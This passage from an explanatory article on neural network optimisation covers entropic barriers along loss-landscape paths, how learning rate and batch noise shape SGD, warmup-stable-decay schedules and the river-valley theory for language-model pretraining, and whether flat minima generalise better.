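So the weights drift along the level floor as if it had a height of ½T ln g(y), with narrow stretches acting as hills. Di Carlo and colleagues write this effective potential as T ln g(y), which leaves out a factor of ½ but does not change the argument. Physicists call such a force entropic, because the loss has no slope along the floor and the weights drift only because they have more places to be where the valley is wide.

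With one steep direction, the effect is mild. If the curvature triples in the middle of the path, the hill is 0.55T high, and over a long time the weights would spend about 58% as much time at a point in the middle as at a point near the ends. But each steep direction adds its own hill, so with 20 directions that all triple in curvature, the middle becomes about 59,000 times less likely than the ends. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the whole set of eigenvalues they estimated shifted upwards along the path, which is when the effect is strong.

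To test the push towards the ends of a path directly, researchers placed a network partway along a path and ran SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. Without this correction, the weights left the path. With it, they drifted back towards the nearest end, even over the last stretch, where the loss goes up. Smaller batches made the return faster, as did larger learning rates after allowing for the greater distance that larger steps cover. The effect was stronger with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each weight, than with plain SGD.

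The curvature kept rising along stretches of the paths where the loss had levelled off, which suggests that the rise is not just due to sharpness tending to increase as the loss falls. Di Carlo and colleagues accept that their choice of paths could bias the results, since the path-finding method may favour certain routes, but they found a similar bump in curvature on straight lines. They also repeated the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues on straight lines. As they moved the split later, the barrier in the loss disappeared before the bump in curvature did.

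### Where a larger learning rate holds the weights back

Both the noise temperature T and the push away from narrow stretches grow with the learning rate η. On a perfectly level floor, a larger η does not confine the weights more tightly in the long run, because a higher T also makes them wander more, and the two effects cancel in the formula. But if the loss slopes down beyond the narrow stretch, a small learning rate lets the weights follow the slope through, while a large one can turn them back.

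Suppose the floor falls with a slope of 0.02, while the curvature across it climbs from 10 to 15 over a distance of 1, so that g′ = 5. The noise acts only across the valley, with σ² = 1. At finite step sizes the average of x² is ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)), and the push back along the floor is ½g′ times that average. At the start of the climb, where the curvature is 10:

| η | Average of x² | Push back | Net effect |
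|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.008 | 0.012 forwards |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.005 backwards |
| 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.055 backwards |

The run with the smallest steps crosses the barrier, and the other two stop at the foot of the climb. The opposite happened at the small round hill in the earlier model, where the walls were less steep and only the run close to the stability limit could pass. Whether a large learning rate gets the weights past an obstacle therefore depends on how the curvature changes there. The curvature increased along the paths that Di Carlo and colleagues measured.

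Ziyin and colleagues found a related limit in their simulations of escape. An intermediate learning rate was best for escaping, because faster escape came with less stability.

Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may help generalisation by keeping SGD away from solutions that fit the training examples but do badly on new data, though they did not test this. If they are right, a large learning rate would help by keeping the weights in a good region, whereas in the 2018 account it helps by moving them out of bad ones.

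### Solutions from SGD and from a method that uses curvature

Comparing two training methods is another way to investigate whether the method shapes the barriers. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD, with batches of 64 images, to L-BFGS, which uses the whole training set and estimates the curvature to choose its direction. They added a search for the best step length along each direction. They trained four small networks on MNIST: a fully connected network, the convolutional network LeNet, an LSTM (a recurrent network), and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the images.

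For each network and method, they kept the 48 of 75 solutions with the lowest training loss. They also saved an early-stopped version of each, taken when the test loss was lowest. They then joined 300 random pairs in each set with smooth curves, adjusted to keep the loss low, and recorded the highest loss on each curve.

In three of the four networks, the SGD solutions had lower barriers between them than the L-BFGS solutions did. The exception was the autoencoder, the only network in which L-BFGS hardly overfitted. The difference also held for the early-stopped solutions, whose test loss was similar for the two methods. L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss in all four networks, so the climb from its solutions to the top of the curve was larger still. Its final solutions had higher barriers between them than its early-stopped ones in only two of the four networks.

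L-BFGS ends each step at the lowest point its step-length search can find along the chosen direction, so the weights never jump past the bottom to the opposite wall. The comparison is relevant to the 2018 claim because L-BFGS does not bounce in this sense, and it ended in more isolated places. But it also removes the sampling noise and rescales its steps according to the curvature, and any of these three differences could be responsible. Yu and Morozov did not vary the learning rate of SGD, which would have been the more direct test.

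Part of the difference may also come from the size of the weights. The final L-BFGS weights were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.73 in the LSTM compared with 0.32 for SGD. Larger weights tend to give more confident outputs, so each mistake adds more to the loss. The loss between two networks with large weights could therefore be higher even if the networks along the path made no more mistakes. Measuring the error along the same curves, as Garipov and colleagues did, would show whether the SGD solutions are better connected.

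## Language-model training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Many language models are now pretrained with a learning-rate schedule much like the trapezoid that Xing and colleagues proposed in 2018. Hu and colleagues introduced this schedule for language models in 2024 as warmup–stable–decay, or WSD. Later explanations of why it works again describe the weights as bouncing high in a valley, but without the barriers.

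### A loss that drops at the end

A WSD run of 100,000 updates might raise the learning rate from zero to its peak over the first 2,000, hold it there until update 90,000, and bring it close to zero over the last 10,000. The usual alternative is a cosine schedule, which starts lowering the rate right after the warmup, so developers must fix the run's length in advance. With WSD, they can extend the constant phase and decide during the run when to begin the decay.

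During the constant phase, the loss improves slowly and stays above that of a cosine run. When the decay begins, the loss drops sharply, often to a lower final value than the cosine run's. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that progress with a cosine schedule instead slowed at the end. They also found that the decay period was critical to the final loss, while the exact length of the warmup mattered little.

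### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, set out to explain why a long phase of slow improvement leads to a better model. They suggested that the loss of a language model is shaped like a valley with a river along the bottom. *Through the River* (2025) lists "ravine", "basin" and "ill-conditioned valley" as names for closely related ideas. In words, the main assumptions are:

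- At each point on the river, the loss slopes only along the flattest direction.
- The loss curves much more strongly in every other direction. These are the hillsides.
- The river bends slowly.
- The slope never falls below a fixed positive minimum.

Under these assumptions, Wen and colleagues proved that gradient descent follows the river at a speed proportional to the learning rate. The distance it travels depends on the sum of the learning rates over all updates, called training time in earlier sections. With mini-batch noise, the loss has two parts. The river part is the loss on the river below the weights, and the hill part is the extra loss from bouncing on the hillsides, which grows in proportion to η.

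A small example shows how this produces the WSD curve. Take one river weight z and 100 hillside weights x₁ to x₁₀₀, with

loss = 4 − 0.1z + ½(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²)

Each hillside gradient has noise of variance 0.4, and both runs start on the river at z = 0. Each run takes 1,000 updates at a constant learning rate, then 100 more on a decay schedule that Wen and colleagues derived for quadratic losses.

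| Stage | η = 0.05: river + hill = loss | η = 0.01: river + hill = loss |
|---|---|---|
| After 500 updates | 3.75 + 0.51 = 4.26 | 3.95 + 0.10 = 4.05 |
| After 1,000 updates | 3.50 + 0.51 = 4.01 | 3.90 + 0.10 = 4.00 |
| After 100 more, with decay | 3.49 + 0.14 = 3.63 | 3.90 + 0.07 = 3.96 |

The large-step run has a higher loss than the small-step run for most of training, and after 1,000 updates the two losses are almost equal. But by then the large-step run has moved five times as far along the valley floor, and this difference shows up in the loss when the learning rate decays.

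The paper gives the hill part in the constant phase as (d − 1)ησ²/2, where d is the number of weights and σ² is the noise variance. This is twice the value from the height formula, which for small steps gives a height of ησ²/4 in each direction. The total should therefore be (d − 1)ησ²/4, the constant behind the table. The extra factor of two arises because a step in the proof omits the ½ from the quadratic approximation of the loss near the river. The main conclusion, that the hill part is proportional to η, still holds. In the decay phase, the constant ½ is correct as an upper bound, because the height takes time to fall after the rate does. The decay schedule starts by halving η at once, and at that moment the height in each direction is still ησ²/4 for the old η, which is half the new rate times σ².

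The theorems cover only small steps. For noise-free descent on hillsides with curvatures between 1 and 10, they require η below 0.005, one fortieth of the stability limit. At such rates the weights do not bounce unless noise pushes them, so all of the height in this theory comes from noise. The theory is also about SGD, whereas language models normally train with Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

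### Speed along the floor

The assumption of a minimum slope means that the loss always falls along the river, so there are no barriers to pass. A large learning rate helps because each update moves the weights further along the river, whereas in the 2018 account it helps because the weights avoid barriers.

The two accounts make different predictions about training with a smaller learning rate for more updates. In the example, a run with η = 0.01 would need 5,000 updates to reach the point on the river that the run with η = 0.05 reached in 1,000. If it also used batches a fifth of the size, it would process the same amount of data and have the same hill part, because ησ² would not change. So in the river valley, a large rate only reduces the number of updates needed. If barriers lay across the floor, the small-step run would get stuck or have to take a different route.

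The two accounts also differ on the roles of the learning rate and noise. Xing and colleagues thought that the learning rate sets the height above the valley floor while small-batch noise moves the weights along the valley. Wen and colleagues assume that the noise acts only across the valley, so it lifts the weights but does not move them down the valley, while the learning rate does both.

*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to momentum, which allows a larger learning rate and so faster movement along the river. Experiments on synthetic functions and language-model pretraining agreed with the predictions.

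The theory also assumes that the steepness of the hillsides hardly changes along the river. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) drops this assumption in a model with two weights, x and y, whose loss is c(y) + ½a(y)x². Here y measures progress downstream, x is the distance from the river, c is the river's height, and a is the curvature of the hillsides. Where the hillsides steepen downstream, noise produces the entropic push that Di Carlo and colleagues described, so a large learning rate can slow or even stop the weights' progress although the river still runs downhill.

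### Looking for the valley in trained models

Like Xing and colleagues, Wen and colleagues looked for the valley by measuring the loss along straight lines, but between points much further apart than one update. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens. The loss on the line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens formed a smooth convex curve with its lowest point in between. They then trained from the 20-billion-token checkpoint for another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. The loss fell steadily along the line from the start of this decay to its end.

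This is good evidence that the weights in the constant phase are high on the sides of something bowl-shaped. It is weaker evidence for a river, because noise in any convex bowl gives the same result. If noise has independently moved two checkpoints away from the floor, their midpoint is on average half as high as they are. In the example, the hill part would be 0.51 at both ends and 0.26 in the middle. The lack of a visible hump is evidence against large barriers on that stretch of the route.

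Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the test on a language model with 160 million weights and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 334,000. In both, the loss dipped along the line between two checkpoints from late in the constant phase, and fell steadily along the line from the start of the decay to its end. The pattern is therefore not specific to language, although the convolutional network needed a longer decay, 35% of training, to match a cosine schedule.

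Belloni and colleagues also examined a rival explanation that involves no river. Schaipp and colleagues had noticed that the loss curve of a language model trained with WSD resembles a theoretical bound for SGD on convex losses. To check whether the convex theory could plausibly apply, Belloni and colleagues compared the downhill direction at many points along the path with the direction to the final weights. The angle between the two was below 90 degrees in nearly every case. Kleinberg and colleagues had found much the same in two kinds of image classifier. Both results count against large barriers on the path, but neither study checked the valley floor beneath it.

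The loss drop at the end of a WSD run can't distinguish between these explanations, since lowering the learning rate reduces the extra loss caused by noise in any bowl-shaped landscape. The river explanation adds the claim that training makes hidden progress during the constant phase.

### Where the steep directions come from

Wen and colleagues suggested that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. To illustrate this, they invented a language made of cities and the names of their residents. In some cities nearly everyone has the same name, and in others the names vary widely. The model has a score for each name in each city and turns the scores into probabilities.

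The total curvature of one city's loss at the best possible weights is 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. If 99% of residents share one name and 1% have another, this is 1 − (0.9801 + 0.0001), or about 0.02. With ten equally common names, it is 0.9. The gentle river directions therefore come from cities where names are predictable, and the steep hillsides from cities where they are not.

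The gradient noise at these weights follows the same pattern, because its variance for each city equals the curvature. Most of the hill part then comes from the unpredictable cities, so the decay phase should mainly improve predictions for them. To test this, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on sentences built from the synthetic data, once with a constant learning rate and once with decay. The decayed run had a larger advantage on cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388) and did slightly worse than the constant run on the predictable cities.

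The correlation is modest but in the predicted direction. The bigram model also reproduced the WSD loss curve. The model's loss is convex in the scores and so has no barriers, which means barriers are not needed to explain the curve.

### Carrying on after the decay

To continue training after a decay in ordinary WSD, developers return to the last checkpoint from the constant phase and discard the decay updates. According to the theory, the decay also moves the weights downstream, so those updates are worth keeping. Wen and colleagues proposed WSD-S (S for "simplified"), which continues directly from the decayed checkpoint and raises the learning rate back to its peak.

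They tested it on models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion weights, each of which had to produce good checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens in a single run:

| Compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| A separate cosine run for each length | Validation loss within 0.006 |
| Repeated cosine cycles in one run (0.6 billion weights, 100 billion tokens) | 0.04 lower loss |
| Ordinary WSD with the same total computation | Lower loss at about 200 billion tokens for every model size, higher only for the smallest model at 25,000 updates |

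Varying the length of the decay between 8% and 12% of training made little difference. The timing of the decay could matter more. In one run, starting it just after a spike in the loss raised the final validation loss by 0.02.

WSD-S's gain over repeated cosine cycles fits the river picture. When Wen and colleagues swapped the schedules halfway, the runs that had started with WSD-S always did better in the second half, even when both schedules had reached similar losses by the swap. They concluded that a long time at a low learning rate harms later training in a way that the loss does not show.

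The near-tie between WSD and separate cosine runs fits the river picture less well. Ignoring warmup, a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak has an average rate of 0.55 times the peak, while a WSD run with 10% decay averages about 0.93. With the same peak rate and number of updates, the WSD run should be about 1.7 times as far down the river. Either the river is nearly level by then, or distance travelled is not the only thing that matters.

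### Generalisation in a single pass

An image classifier may see each training picture hundreds of times, so its training error can be far lower than its error on new pictures. A language model in pretraining rarely sees the same text twice. Belloni and colleagues, for example, trained their language model on about 3 billion tokens from a collection of 627 billion, less than half a percent. The training loss on each new batch is therefore close to a validation loss, because it measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

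The last step of the 2018 claim, that passing above barriers leads to solutions that generalise better, then has much less to explain. If a schedule gives a lower validation loss, that is mostly because it optimises better on the same data. Generalisation in the stronger sense matters again when developers test the model on other tasks, such as answering science questions, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specialised data set).

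### Curvature in large models

The theory of Wen and colleagues leaves out bouncing caused by the step size itself. To learn whether large models bounce for that reason, researchers need to know the models' sharpness, which takes a great deal of computing power to calculate at that scale.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, used critical sharpness, which takes less computation to measure than the true sharpness. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss. They find that rate by doubling or halving a first guess and then narrowing the range, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. On the parabola with a = 10, a step raises the loss once η exceeds 0.2, so the critical sharpness is 2/0.2 = 10, the true curvature. With many weights, it is roughly an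 average of the curvatures in all directions, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each, so it is usually below the true sharpness.

For Adam, the relevant curvature is the curvature after the optimiser has scaled each weight separately. Momentum also raises the stability limit, to about 19 times 2/η at the common setting of 0.9. In small GPT-style models trained with WSD, Kalra and colleagues found that this adjusted sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same course but hovered below the limit. During the constant phase, the weights were therefore probably bouncing because of the step size as well as noise, a case the river-valley theorems do not cover.

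In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness fell quickly early in training and then rose for the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising through a later training stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The learning rate was falling throughout, so a rising stability limit could explain the increase.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the early fall in sharpness in models with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. When they cut the warmup to 16 updates, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of the warmup, and higher peak learning rates gave bigger spikes. They concluded that warmup keeps the steps small until the weights have left this sharp region. The warmup length needed grew in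 proportion to the peak rate up to about 0.004, but this relationship did not hold at twice that rate.

Later in training, smaller batches led to wider basins and larger batches to deeper ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small batches and increasing the batch size late in training. They report that this performs about as well as lowering the learning rate, as we would expect if the final drop in loss comes from a smaller η/B.

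### Stopping without a decay

A lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without decaying the learning rate. They then fine-tuned each model on instruction-following data, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each. In some experiments they added a mid-training stage on selected text before fine-tuning. The table compares the scores of the models without decay with the best score from any decaying schedule. Each score is an average over tests of instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

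| Weights | Constant rate during | Loss before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pretraining | 0.071 higher | 0.3 higher |
| 8 billion | Pretraining | 0.127 higher | 1.1 higher |
| 1 billion | Pretraining and mid-training | 0.062 higher | 0.8 higher |
| 8 billion | Pretraining and mid-training | 0.102 higher | 1.1 higher |

A loss 0.127 higher means that the model gives the correct next token about 12% less probability on a typical prediction. Yet the models trained without learning-rate decay did better after fine-tuning, which Yano and colleagues attributed to their being in flatter regions of the loss. The gain of 0.3 points is slight compared with the differences of up to 0.9 points among the decaying schedules. The gains for the larger model are more convincing.

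### Learning rates in fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though it improves the base model. Springer and colleagues named this effect catastrophic overtraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied how learning rates affect it.

Researchers fine-tuned four models, each with about 1 billion weights, on examples of helpful conversation at a range of learning rates. They compared the runs at the same fine-tuning loss, so a better fit to the new data could not explain any difference. The models fine-tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original models.

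To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the change in the representations at points along single updates, much as Xing and colleagues had measured the loss. On average the loss along a step was convex, while the representations changed roughly in proportion to the step's length, so larger steps changed the representations more for the same reduction in loss. For example, suppose a step of length s lowers the loss by 2s − s² and shifts the representations by s. A step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.75, so the representations shift by 0.67 for each unit of loss reduction. That ratio rises to 1 for a step of 1 and to 2 for a step of 1.5, which overshoots the minimum.

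They then linked this to the learning-rate decay in pretraining. True sharpness took too much compute to measure, so they estimated it by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In two models trained with WSD, SmolLM3 and Apertus, this estimate stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the decay began. From the same point, SmolLM3 lost more of its general ability in fine-tuning. Starting fine-tuning from a sharper point had much the same effect as using a larger learning rate, because each step overshot more.

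The evidence that learning-rate decay increases sharpness, and that sharpness in turn causes forgetting, is incomplete. Rofin and colleagues tried to test the first link by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 updates, with and without a decay from update 1,000. Sharpness followed similar curves in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a switch to different training text disturbed it, and they do not claim to have shown causality. Still, the results of Yano and colleagues fit this explanation, because the models that skipped the decay were flatter and adapted better.

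A high learning rate can be useful in fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues measured the smallest step on new data that would raise the loss on the original pretraining text, and described larger steps as leaving the "pre-trained basin". They fine-tuned OLMo-2 on mixtures of mathematics and pretraining text. Scores on school mathematics problems were highest with a high learning rate and little pretraining text, which took the model out of the basin, but scores on a broad knowledge test held up best when the model stayed inside it. The best compromise was a learning rate of 0.00003 with about 60% pretraining text, close to the 70% that their curvature measurements suggested. Leaving the basin in this sense only means that the loss on pretraining text rises, so the mathematics gain does not show that the model crossed a barrier to reach a better solution.

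## Flat minima, and cases where larger learning rates generalise worse

The 2018 claim concludes that passing above barriers leads to solutions that generalise better. Researchers often explain this by saying that large learning rates take the weights to flatter minima, which generalise better. There is good evidence that larger learning rates lead to flatter minima. At the edge of stability, a larger learning rate holds the sharpness down, and Yang and colleagues found that runs with more noise hopped to flatter valleys. However, flatter minima only tend to generalise better, and this depends on the task, the architecture and how flatness is measured. In one kind of network, larger learning rates lead to flatter minima but worse predictions.

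### Why flat minima might generalise

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the original case for flat minima in 1997. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), they defined a flat minimum by the size of the connected region around it where the training loss stays about the same. They argued that a flat minimum takes less information to describe. Suppose we can accept an extra loss of 0.005. On a parabola with curvature 1, any weight within 0.1 of the minimum will do. With curvature 10,000, the weight has to be within 0.001, which takes two more decimal places to write down. A network whose weights need fewer digits is simpler, and simpler networks should overfit less.

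Keskar and colleagues revived the idea about twenty years later, when they found that SGD tends to end in sharp minima with large batches and in flat ones with small batches. A common explanation for why flatness matters is that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. If the shift is 0.1, the test loss at the training minimum is 0.005 above its lowest value when the curvature is 1, and 0.5 above it when the curvature is 100.

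The broadest evidence that flat minima generalise better is a correlation. Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared many measures of network complexity in a large set of experiments. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) reports that the measures based on sharpness correlated most strongly with generalisation. It adds that this does not show that flatness causes good generalisation, since small batches, for example, could produce both.

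Foret and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Galli and colleagues see SAM's success across many datasets as a sign that flatter minima may be better, at least on average.

### The same network, sharp or flat

Dinh and colleagues objected that most measures of sharpness depend on how we write a network down, as well as on what it computes. A network with two weights shows the problem:

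output = v·ReLU(ux)

Take one training example, x = 1 with correct answer 1, and a loss of half the squared error. Any positive u and v with uv = 1 fit it perfectly. All these pairs give the same output for every possible input, so their test loss is also the same. But the sharpness at such a minimum is u² + v², which varies enormously:

| u | v | Sharpness | Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 |
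|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 50 |

The last column is close to the measure that Keskar and colleagues used. The region measure of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fails in a different way, because it makes every minimum equally flat. The low-loss region is a strip along the curve uv = 1, which gets narrower as u grows but never ends. The strip covers the same area between u = 1 and u = 2 as between u = 2 and u = 4, and the same again each time u doubles, so its total area is infinite.

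Dinh and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks of any size. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by it leaves the output unchanged, so every minimum with any curvature has an equivalent that is as sharp as we like. They found no such problem for one version of Keskar and colleagues' measure, which uses only randomly chosen directions.

Rescaling also undermines the shift argument. If we measure a weight in units ten times as large, the curvature becomes a hundred times as large and the shift between the training and test losses becomes a tenth as large, so the extra test loss stays at 0.005.

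A large step can still restrict which function the network learns. Suppose the correct answer is c instead of 1. The flattest version of the solution has u = v = √c and a sharpness of 2c. With η = 0.1 the stability limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle on some version if c is at most 10, but on none if c is 11. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of argument to show that large steps stop a diffusion model from copying its training examples.

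Kamber and Parhi cite proofs that flat minima generalise well in low-rank matrix recovery and in two-layer networks. Low-rank matrix recovery reconstructs a large table with a simple underlying structure from limited measurements. In the two-weight example, flatter solutions have smaller products uv, and the equivalent for matrices favours simple structure, which suggests why flatness could help in matrix recovery. The title of a 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, states a limit of the result for two-layer networks. The curse is that guarantees weaken quickly as the number of inputs grows.

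### A measure that rescaling can't change

Ahmed and colleagues tried to answer Dinh and colleagues with a measure called relative curvature, which divides the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the network's predictions. Ahmed and colleagues proved that exact relative curvature is the same for every version of a network. In the two-weight example, the loss curves 50 times as much at (0.1, 10) as at (1, 1), but the squared change in the prediction is also 50 times as large, so the ratio is 1 at both points.

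But the ratio is also 1 for every other value of c. With a squared-error loss and a perfect fit, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are identical, so the exact measure is the same for good and bad solutions. The two matrices can differ under the classification loss that Ahmed and colleagues used.

Their experiments relied on an estimate that keeps only the diagonal entries of both matrices and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately unaffected by rescaling. The table gives their results for SGD at η = 0.01, averaged over three runs:

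| Images | Batch size | Relative curvature | Ordinary curvature (sum of eigenvalues) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 826 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,659 | 76.6% |

On MNIST, the flatter networks were more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate network had intermediate curvature. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to noise that kept the runs with the smallest batches from converging within 30 epochs.

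The two curvature columns rise nearly in proportion. The relative curvature is about 500 times the ordinary one on MNIST and 430 to 480 times on CIFAR-10. The added constant could explain this if it is much larger than most of the Fisher entries, because the relative curvature estimate would then divide everything by nearly the same number. The objection of Dinh and colleagues would then apply to this estimate almost as much as to ordinary sharpness.

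The two measures can also disagree. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128, Adam reached a lower relative curvature than SGD (226,738 against 386,247) but a higher ordinary curvature (1,158 against 826). Adam's test accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.4% against 80.3%, so the ordinary measure was the better predictor here.

Ahmed and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the gap between test and training loss, and wrote that the bound grows with relative curvature. But the printed formula has relative curvature in the denominator, so the bound shrinks as curvature grows. Unless this is a misprint, the formula doesn't support their conclusion that flatter minima generalise better.

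### When SGD moves to sharper solutions

SGD does not always move towards flat regions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved a model in which SGD can end at a sharper solution even though flatter ones fit equally well. The model is a linear network with several layers, trained on examples whose labels contain random errors (label noise). As in the two-weight example, rescaling the layers gives infinitely many equivalent solutions.

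They started from the modified loss that Geiping and colleagues also used, which adds a penalty on the batch gradients to the training loss. The best solutions all have the same training loss, so the penalty determines which of them SGD reaches. It favours solutions where the gradients fluctuate least, and these are the flattest only if all the outputs are equally noisy.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and each output should equal its own input. The first layer multiplies input 1 by a₁ and input 2 by a₂, and the second layer divides by the same numbers. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first output and s on the second. Measuring sharpness as the sum of the eigenvalues, as Xu and colleagues do, gives

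sharpness = 2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

fluctuation = (1 + s²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + s²/a₂²)

The flattest solution has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a sharpness of 8. Minimising the fluctuation instead gives:

| s | a₁² | a₂² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 18.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.014 | 145.7 |

Errors in the first output disturb every second-layer weight that feeds it, including the weight on the second hidden signal. Making that signal smaller reduces the disturbance, but the second layer then needs a larger weight to get the second output right. The larger weight adds little fluctuation, because the second output has hardly any noise, but it makes the loss steep.

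Xu and colleagues also trained multi-layer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers, and found sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven, up to a plateau that they attribute to limited training time. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness stopped rising. They suggest that language has this kind of uneven noise, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns or verbs.

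The model weakens the claim that SGD noise leads to flat minima, but its theory assumes a very small η and so does not cover large learning rates. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large rates could suppress the move towards sharpness. They do not claim that the sharper solutions generalise better or worse.

### A flat solution that fails on new data

Training can reach a flat minimum that does badly on new data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) proves that this can happen with a convex loss, which has no barriers.

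They built on an older construction in which each training example is a list of random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there is one weight for each position. The loss on an example is half the sum of the squared weights at the positions where its bit is 1. With ten examples and 1,024 positions, there is a 63% chance that at least one position is 0 in all ten examples. A weight of 1 at that position adds nothing to the training loss, but it adds an average of 0.25 to the loss on new examples, where the bit is 1 half the time.

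This solution is not flat yet, because the loss rises when other weights move away from zero. To flatten it, Schliserman and colleagues replaced the sum of squares with its square root, subtracted a fixed radius, set negative values to zero and squared the result. With a radius of 0.5, the training loss is zero everywhere within 0.5 of the bad solution, but the average loss on new examples is still 0.0625.

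They also added a weight that counts in every example. If that weight is 0.5 and all the others are 0, the loss is zero on every possible example, so this solution generalises perfectly, unlike the flat one. It is sharp, though, because increasing the weight immediately raises the loss.

Training methods that look for flat minima can also end at ones that generalise badly. Schliserman and colleagues analysed a version of SAM that takes each gradient at the worst point within a distance r. In their construction, when r is larger than the flat radius ρ, each update with learning rate η adds a step of size η(r − ρ) in a new direction that no training example constrains. If each of these steps has size 0.01, then after 10,000 updates the weights are a distance of 1 from where they should be. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise as well as possible in the same setting.

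These are worst cases, because the number of weights has to grow exponentially with the number of training examples, and the problem also has flat solutions that generalise perfectly, such as setting every weight to zero. The proof shows that flatness alone can't guarantee good generalisation, but it gives little reason to expect this failure in practice.

### The flattest point of all

In a more practical failure, some of Galli and colleagues' runs got stuck at the lowest possible sharpness, 2/K. With squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to the final layer's bias terms (constants added to the outputs) is exactly 2/K whatever the rest of the network does, so sharpness can't go lower.

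In these runs, at least 95% of the units in some layer had outputs close to zero. Almost no information about the image reached the final layer, so the network gave nearly the same answer for every image. With ten classes, the best constant output is 0.1 for each class, which gives an average squared error of 0.09 and the accuracy of random guessing. The loss is flat at such a point because changing most of the weights barely changes the output.

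The stuck runs reached the minimum sharpness within about 100 updates, while runs that came close to it only after more than 1,000 updates often reached a low training loss and high test accuracy. Capping the step size often gave better test accuracy than a method that sets its steps from the curvature.

Galli and colleagues concluded that flatter is not always better, especially when the runs being compared have different training losses. The stuck runs show that minimising sharpness is a poor goal in itself, but they had learned almost nothing, so they don't refute the claim that flatness helps among networks that fit the data equally well. The researchers also say that the accuracy results need to be confirmed with more training images.

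### Larger steps and longer sequences

Kamber and Parhi compared networks that fit the training data equally well and found that larger learning rates led to flatter minima and worse predictions. They studied length generalisation, the ability to handle sequences longer than those seen in training, in linear recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a summary of it in a hidden state. For each new item, they multiply the hidden state by the same weight matrix and add the item multiplied by a second matrix. A third matrix turns the hidden state into a prediction of the next item.

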